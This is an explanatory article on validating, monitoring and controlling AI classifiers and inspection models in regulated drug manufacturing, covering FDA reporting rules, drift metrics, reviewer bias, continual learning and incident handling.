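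If the experts had found no high-risk reports in the class, the firm could have shortened the review with a written rule for late paperwork, which would be easier to defend than AI. The classifier is worth using only if it finds the few serious cases in a class that is otherwise minor.

The procedure has to define the class by a fixed rule, and staff need training in filing reports correctly. Validation should include reports that resemble late paperwork but describe a more serious problem, such as a balance that gave wrong weights. In the United States, this step also conflicts with FDA's broad "any output" demand, as quoted in National Law Review.

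The last step suits vial inspection and some process control better than deviation grading. For example, a model might adjust a fermenter's temperature by up to half a degree within a range the firm has already validated. The firm would test it in simulation and at small scale, then run production batches with an operator watching. Separate conventional controls should enforce the limit, so that a fault in the model can't disable that limit. The operator's procedure would change from choosing the temperature to monitoring the system and taking over when necessary, and training should include practice at taking over. The firm may also have to repeat part of its process validation.

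Reducing the AI's authority should be easier than expanding it. Any qualified reviewer at the invented firm can suspend a step immediately, but only the quality unit can restore it. Suspension works only if the firm keeps the older procedure current and enough people trained to use it.

### When to involve FDA

An approved drug application describes how the company makes and tests the product. Under 21 CFR 314.70, the company must notify FDA of changes to the conditions in that application. The method of notification depends on how likely the change is to harm the product in ways that affect its safety or effectiveness.

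| Potential for harm | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Substantial | Files a supplement and waits for FDA's approval before distributing product made with the change |
| Moderate | Files a supplement, usually at least 30 days before distribution |
| Minimal | Describes the change in its next annual report |

21 CFR 601.12 sets similar rules for biological products. FDA's 2021 draft guidance refers makers of injectables to both sections when they change a process meant to keep out visible particles.

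Applications do not normally describe how a company grades deviations, so the hypothetical classifier probably needs no supplement. Inspectors can still examine it. For vial inspection, the company should check whether its application describes the manual method. A process model that stays within approved operating ranges may need only an annual report, but one that widens a range or replaces a release test could well need prior approval. A company that is unsure should ask FDA before the change takes effect.

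Section 314.70 also lets a company submit a protocol that sets out the tests and acceptance criteria for a planned type of change. If FDA approves the protocol, later changes that meet the criteria may qualify for a reduced reporting category. This could help a manufacturer that plans to install the same inspection model on several lines.

FDA's Emerging Technology Program lets companies discuss a new manufacturing technology with agency staff before filing an application or supplement that relies on it. A learned model that controls a process is a plausible candidate for the program, unlike a text classifier that never appears in an application. The discussion is most useful before the company finishes its validation plan, while it can still change what evidence it collects.

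The company should also ask what returning to manual inspection would require. If a supplement replaces manual inspection with a machine and removes the manual method from the application, switching back may itself be a reportable change.

### When the evidence stays insufficient

The invented firm has four options after missing its margin. First, it could extend the shadow run. If the second year exactly repeated the first, the upper end of the interval would fall to just under 2 points and the classifier would pass. But extending a run because it failed means taking a second look at the data. A 97.5% interval would allow for that, but the firm would then need about 310 high-risk cases at the same rates, or a little over two and a half years in total.

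The plant could pool its results with those of other sites. Five similar plants would produce 600 high-risk deviations in a year. Their products and report forms may differ, though, and a good pooled result could hide poor performance at one site. FDA similarly cautions in its draft guidance on particles that inspection procedures carried over from another site may not be suitable. Pooling is reasonable if each site contributes enough cases to reveal a serious failure and no site gets more authority than its own results support.

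A prepared set is quicker and can include rare hazards. But people behave differently when many cases are defective, so FDA recommends that a test set usually contain no more than 10–20% defective units. At 10%, a set with 485 high-risk reports would need 4,850 reports in all, which would take one grader about 800 hours to read at ten minutes each. A fair test of the graders' miss rate requires the ordinary reports, although the classifier's miss rate can be measured on the high-risk reports alone.

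Another risk of artificial cases is that a neural network may learn to recognize the imitation instead of the defect. *Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)* gives the example of a plaster imitation of a freeze-dried drug, which looks matte where the real product reflects light. Invented deviation reports could cause the same problem if one person wrote all the dangerous ones in a recognizable style.

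The last option is to keep full review permanently. The firm would still have to monitor its reviewers, which Bhandari considers harder than testing the model because most teams have far more practice at testing software than at showing that people review consistently. Staff would also continue to grade all 1,200 reports, so the firm would save no reading time.

For the invented firm, the best choice is full review with the classifier as a second reader. This could reduce the misses from eight to two without requiring proof that the classifier can replace anyone. The firm can keep collecting expert-graded cases and reconsider this choice if the classifier later meets a margin set in advance.

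## Controlling the system after it goes live

Bhandari wrote in Pharmaceutical Online that a client's deviation tool, trained on data from a sterile site, had always rated the packaging site's deviations medium or low risk, although some should have been high-risk. A periodic review found the problem by comparing the tool's ratings by site.

This is one practitioner's report about an unnamed client, with no figures, so it is weak evidence of how common such faults are. But it shows a limit of reviewing cases one at a time. A reviewer reading one packaging report can reasonably accept "medium", but can't see from it the warning sign that no report from the site ever received "high".

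Counting the high grades at each site might have raised the question early. If 10% of deviations at every site deserved a high grade (an invented rate), a site would have about a 4% chance of having no high grades in 30 reports, and a 0.2% chance in 60. A count of zero would justify asking experts to reread some reports, though it wouldn't prove a fault, because packaging may really have fewer serious deviations.

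### Performance, inputs and people

Under clause 10.3 of the draft Annex 22 published by PIC/S, firms should regularly monitor a model's performance to detect changes in the system, such as failing lights. Under clause 10.4, they should check that the inputs still fall within the model's intended use and define metrics to track any drift in those inputs. Under clause 3.3, firms should also monitor the operators where they have tested the model less.

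Performance is easiest to monitor in vial inspection, because staff can run known defective vials through the machine before each batch. With deviations, staff may not learn the right answer until months later, if ever. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes how hospitals obtain substitute answers for checking an imaging model. A language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports, software compares them with the imaging model's predictions, and staff inspect the discrepancies. The invented firm could similarly compare its classifier's labels with final investigation reports, although substitute answers also contain errors, according to the review.

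The share of reports labeled "high-risk" is available sooner. In the invented shadow year, the classifier labeled 150 of 1,200 reports high-risk, or 12.5%. If the underlying rate stays the same and the firm receives 100 reports a month, the monthly count will nearly always fall between 3 and 22, within three standard deviations of the average. The firm can plot the count on a control chart and investigate any month outside those limits. But if only ten reports a month come from packaging, the classifier could stop labeling any of them high-risk without moving the total outside its limits. The firm therefore also needs a separate count of high-risk packaging reports over several months.

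Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, describe monitoring as a choice between kinds of alarm. An overall average is easy to interpret but slow to reveal a problem. Checks on subgroups are more sensitive, but they need more data and a correction for the number of tests. Several of the researchers work at FDA's center for medical devices, but the paper is research, not agency policy.

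To monitor reviewers, a firm can track how often each one changes a label and how long each review takes. If the number of changes falls, either the model has improved or the reviewers have stopped checking. The firm can help tell which by planting errors, as it already does to qualify reviewers. The design of the review screen can also affect how many errors people correct. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checking AI-suggested entries from emissions tables corrected fewer mistakes when they had to supply the right answer for each entry they rejected. If reviewers have to fill in a long form to change a grade, they will probably leave some wrong grades uncorrected.

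### Measuring a change in the inputs

Banks use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether current customers still resemble those on whom they built a credit model. The calculation works for deviations too. The firm sorts cases into groups and compares each group's current share, *p*, with its baseline share, *q*:

PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p* / *q*)

The result is zero if no share has changed. Suppose packaging deviations at the invented firm rise from 10% of all reports to 30%.

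| Group | Baseline share | Current share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 × ln(0.30 / 0.10) = 0.22 |
| Everything else | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.20 × ln(0.70 / 0.90) = 0.05 |
| **PSI** | | | **0.27** |

By convention, an index value below 0.10 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, so 0.27 would trigger an alert. Such rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) note in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. One difficulty is that these thresholds ignore the number of cases. If the firm sorted 100 reports a month into ten equal groups, the index would exceed 0.10 in about a third of months by chance. Simulating many samples from the baseline shows how high the index can go when nothing has changed, but with very large samples even a trivial shift stands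 out.

The index also doesn't measure consequences. If product mix-ups tripled from 1% of reports to 3%, the PSI would be only 0.02, though any quality manager would want to know about the increase. The rise in packaging matters because the classifier missed five of the 30 high-risk packaging deviations in the invented shadow year. If packaging grew from 120 reports to 360 and the rates within each area stayed the same, the classifier would miss about 16 of 160 high-risk deviations across the plant. Its plant-wide miss rate would double from 5% to 10% without any change to the software.

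A shift can also come from a change in how people record events. A new report form might move label-printer faults from "equipment" to "packaging" while the plant runs exactly as before. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that the index can't distinguish a change in recording from a change in the plant, so someone has to find out which it is.

The index can't be calculated for a group missing from the baseline, such as the packaging site at Bhandari's client, because the formula would divide by zero. The review rule's check for unfamiliar inputs should catch the first such case instead.

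Windmann and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between whole distributions of sensor readings, for example with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative curves. Engineers can then rank the sensors by that distance to decide which to investigate first.

### When reviewers stop being an independent check

After launch, the easiest performance measure to collect is the share of the AI's proposals that reviewers approve, but it is misleading because reviewers see each proposal before deciding and can be influenced by it. At Bhandari's client, for example, the approval rate for the packaging grades would have looked excellent.

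Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect with 410 people, who labeled quotations from community conversations by theme. Some saw a language model's suggestions and others worked alone. Those who saw suggestions adopted them so often that the model scored significantly higher when it was graded against their labels. They worked no faster than the others but felt more confident. They failed checks of basic understanding no more often, so inattention probably doesn't explain the result. The themes were open to interpretation, and the effect may be weaker where facts settle the answer. Grading deviations involves both facts and interpretation.

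Waiting for the true outcome doesn't fully solve the problem, because the AI can influence the outcome too. Feng and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians arrange follow-up for the patients it flags. If the follow-up works, those patients stay well and the model's correct warnings look like false alarms. Similarly, a deviation labeled "not high-risk" gets a short investigation, which can make a wrong label look right. Medical researchers have long seen this problem, which they call verification bias, in tests whose results determine who gets a biopsy.

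Blind samples restore an independent check. Software draws reports at random and hides the AI's label on each one until a qualified person has graded it. Experts then settle any differences between the two grades, and an investigator looks more closely at some of the low grades, as in the shadow period. This requires only staff time in a drug plant, because the firm can act on the stricter grade, whereas the equivalent in a hospital may mean choosing patients' treatment at random.

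The firm can sample more heavily where it expects trouble, provided it adjusts the estimate for the different sampling rates. Suppose the invented firm has started letting reviewers see labels first. It blind-grades half of its 120 packaging reports and a tenth of the other 1,080, and finds two missed high-risk deviations in the packaging sample and one in the other. Each packaging miss represents two and the other miss represents ten, so the estimate for the year is 2 × 2 + 1 × 10 = 14. This estimate is rough because most of it comes from a single case, but it is much better than reporting only the three misses found.

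If the firm keeps the classifier as a second reader, every report already has a grade that a grader entered before seeing the classifier's label. Experts still need to check a sample of the reports on which the grader and the classifier agree.

### What counts as a change

Under clause 10.1 of the draft, change control covers the model, the system around it and the whole process it is used in, including physical objects that serve as input. The firm should document each change and decide whether to retest. Under clause 10.2, it should also be able to detect unauthorized changes. The invented firm could do this by calculating a fingerprint of the model file every night and comparing it with the approved version's.

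The responses below are invented, and a firm would set its own according to risk.

| Change | What could go wrong | Minimum response |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | It misses cases that the old version caught | Full test, then a shadow run |
| Threshold | Fewer dangerous cases reach a reviewer | Apply the new threshold to logged scores from fresh expert-graded cases |
| Prompt | Answers and confidence scores both shift | Full test, including calibration |
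| Supplier's update to a hosted model | The firm is using a model it never tested | Suspend use and treat it as a new model |
| Server or database software | Text reaches the model in a different form | Rerun archived cases and require identical outputs |
| Camera or lighting | Defects become harder to see | Rerun the set of known defective vials |
| New product | Its defects or terms are unfamiliar | Test on examples, with full review until there are enough |
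| New site | Staff describe the same events differently | Shadow run at that site |

Bhandari's client has adopted a rule like the last one, requiring a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site that was not part of its training.

Rerunning archived cases works well for a deterministic classifier, because even one different output shows that something has changed. After retraining, outputs are supposed to change, so the rerun can't replace a full test.

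Arnold & Porter lists authority over model changes among the subjects an inspection may cover. The hypothetical firm lets its data scientists build a new version of the model, but only the quality unit can release it.

A new version that passes its tests should run in shadow mode while the approved version stays in use. Suppose the hypothetical firm retrains its classifier on packaging reports, and the two versions disagree on 18 of 600 live reports over six months. Experts find the new version right on 13 and the old one right on five, but two of those five are high-risk deviations in sterile filling that the new version missed. The firm should find out why it missed them before releasing it, or consider releasing it only for packaging reports.

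The experts must not see either version's label. They also should not treat the approved grades as correct, because the old version's proposals may have influenced the reviewers, which would make the new version look worse than it is.

### Models that keep learning

A frozen model slowly becomes out of date, so some engineers would rather let it keep learning. Müller, Keine and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Dynamic AI-Enabled Computerized Systems for GMP Usage*, published in the magazine of the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE). Their example is a line that molds plastic syringes. Its raw materials vary between batches and suppliers, and its machines behave differently in month 60 than in month 1. Replacing a worn part leaves the others worn, so the combination of old and new parts keeps changing. Training data that ends at a fixed date can't include all these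 combinations.

The system learns from hundreds of machine signals and recommends new settings within ranges the manufacturer already validated. In the first stage of the plan, the system runs in parallel and its recommendations are optional. This is looser than shadow mode because the process expert can see the recommendations. In the second stage, a person accepts or rejects each one. In the third, the model updates itself automatically, but a new version goes live only if the process is within specification and the version scores better on preset quality measures. The plan leaves fully closed-loop retraining for later work.

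Müller and colleagues report 5% more output, 30% less variation in output between shifts and fewer short stops, compared with a line that had no optimization tool. The line still inspected every syringe, so a bad recommendation was more likely to produce scrap than to reach a patient. The gains are useful, but the article doesn't compare the tool with a frozen model on the same line, so it can't show how much of the gain came from continued learning.

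The main argument for freezing a model is that the firm knows which model it tested. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that if a model updates with every data point, it may be impossible to trace exactly how a given version behaved at a given time. They recommend saving interim versions, setting limits within which the model may evolve, and switching to a stable model if the model moves outside those limits. They also concede that continual learning can give too much weight to recent events.

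Where the model gets its feedback matters even more. The syringe line's machines supply new data that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but a deviation classifier would have to learn from grades given by people who have seen its proposals. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a model feedback loop, in which training or validation data depend on decisions that earlier predictions influenced. If the tool at Bhandari's client had retrained itself on approved grades, it would have learned that packaging deviations are never high-risk.

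A firm can still improve a frozen model by collecting expert-graded cases, retraining once or twice a year and releasing each version through change control. This would also fit the draft's restriction to static models in critical uses, and it seems clearly better than continued learning for grading deviations. Continued learning is easier to defend for machine settings, because validated ranges limit what the model can do and a separate inspection checks every unit.

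### Agreeing changes with FDA in advance

If an approved drug application describes an AI system, each retraining may require a supplement. Companies could avoid this by using the advance protocols allowed under section 314.70, which FDA calls comparability protocols. FDA issued final guidance on them in 2022. The company must still run the agreed tests for each change and report the results.

A protocol for a hypothetical vial inspection model might cover retraining on new images from the same cameras. It would specify the defect kit, the minimum detection rate for each defect type and the maximum false rejection rate. It would not cover a new camera or a new type of model. If a retrained version failed any test, the company would keep the old one.

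ICH Q12, an international guideline that FDA adopted in 2021, adds the concept of established conditions, which are the parts of an application necessary to assure product quality. A company must report changes in these conditions to the regulator, but it can propose which details qualify and how it will report each change. For the inspection model, it might propose the detection rates as established conditions and manage the model's internal parameters under its own quality system. FDA would have to agree, and few public examples show how it would treat a learned model.

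Neither route suits a model that changes with every data point, because there is no finished version to test before each change takes effect. The syringe line's third stage would fit these routes better, since each new version has to pass a check before it is used. FDA's "predetermined change control plans" for AI are a separate arrangement for medical devices.

### When the system fails

Suppose the invented firm lets "not high-risk" labels on reports of late calibration paperwork take effect without review, except for a 10% sample. In mid-June, a reviewer finds that one of the sampled reports actually describes a balance that gave wrong weights.

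The firm first suspends the classifier's authority for that class and has people grade every report. It keeps the model, logs and settings unchanged because investigators will need them.

The firm then works out which earlier decisions could have the same fault. It starts from the last date on which it has good evidence that the system worked. If a new report form introduced on 1 March caused the problem, the firm looks at reports since then. If nobody knows the cause, it goes back to launch. At 80 reports a year, there have been about 23 in this class since March, and people can reread them all in a day.

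When a larger system has a fault, its operator has to search past decisions for errors. For an inspection machine, the operator could rerun a corrected model on saved images and examine every vial whose result changes, plus a random sample of the rest in case the corrected model shares the fault. A deterministic model makes this easier because it repeats the same mistake on identical input.

The company next traces each misgraded deviation to its batches and holds any that are still in its warehouse. The investigation under section 211.192 extends to batches already shipped, and the distribution records that Part 211 requires show where they went. For a drug with an approved application, 21 CFR 314.81 gives the company three working days to report certain problems to FDA, including a distributed batch that fails its specifications. The period starts when the company receives the information,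 so the company can't delay the report until someone has explained the model's error. A separate rule for biological products sets a limit of 45 days. The company may need a recall if the reopened investigation shows that a batch is defective, but a wrong grade alone doesn't mean that it is.

It is worth correcting the cause only after that, and the cause may not be where the failure appeared. In Pharmaceutical Online's *You Can't CAPA What You Can't Locate*, consultant Kayla Britt describes an AI agent that checks batch records and sends exceptions to quality staff. The agent compares a result with the limit in a document that is current and approved but covers a different strength of the product. The result passes, so nobody sees an exception, and quality staff approve the record.

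The comparison in that investigation was correct for the document the agent used, so "the agent missed it" would be a poor conclusion, and retraining the model might change nothing. A better correction would make the software check that the document's strength matches the batch's and stop if they differ. Britt also warns against dismissing such failures as normal variation in a probabilistic system. In her approach, investigators may call a failure intrinsic only after ruling out defects they can locate, including errors in the data the system inherited. They also need a validated baseline of failure rates for comparison.

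Bhandari's client made the mistake of using the tool at a site for which nobody had prepared it. The new change-control rule protects the next site, but it doesn't correct old grades. Any firm in that position also has to reopen the deviations it closed with the wrong grade.

### Keeping people able to do the work

Suspending an AI system is safe only if people can take over. At the invented firm, going back from 570 reviews a year to 1,200 would add about two hours of reading a week, at ten minutes a report. The bigger concern is that reviewers may lose skill. Those who see only the cases that the rule selects get a skewed sample, because up to one in five of those cases is high-risk, compared with one in ten of all reports. They may forget what an ordinary deviation looks like, or fail to notice the unusual detail that makes one dangerous.

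The blind samples can also serve as practice if every grader grades some each month. New graders should learn on reports without labels before they see any of the classifier's proposals. The firm could also switch the classifier off for a week each year, which would show whether the manual procedure is still current and whether anyone has come to rely on the AI for something outside its approved use.

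In vial inspection, people can't take over from the machine at full speed. If a person needs ten seconds per vial, it would take 50 inspectors to keep up with a machine that checks 300 a minute. No plant keeps that many qualified inspectors in reserve, so its realistic fallback is to stop the line or return to an earlier inspection program that it has kept validated. The plant still needs a few qualified inspectors to check samples of the vials the machine accepted before it was stopped.
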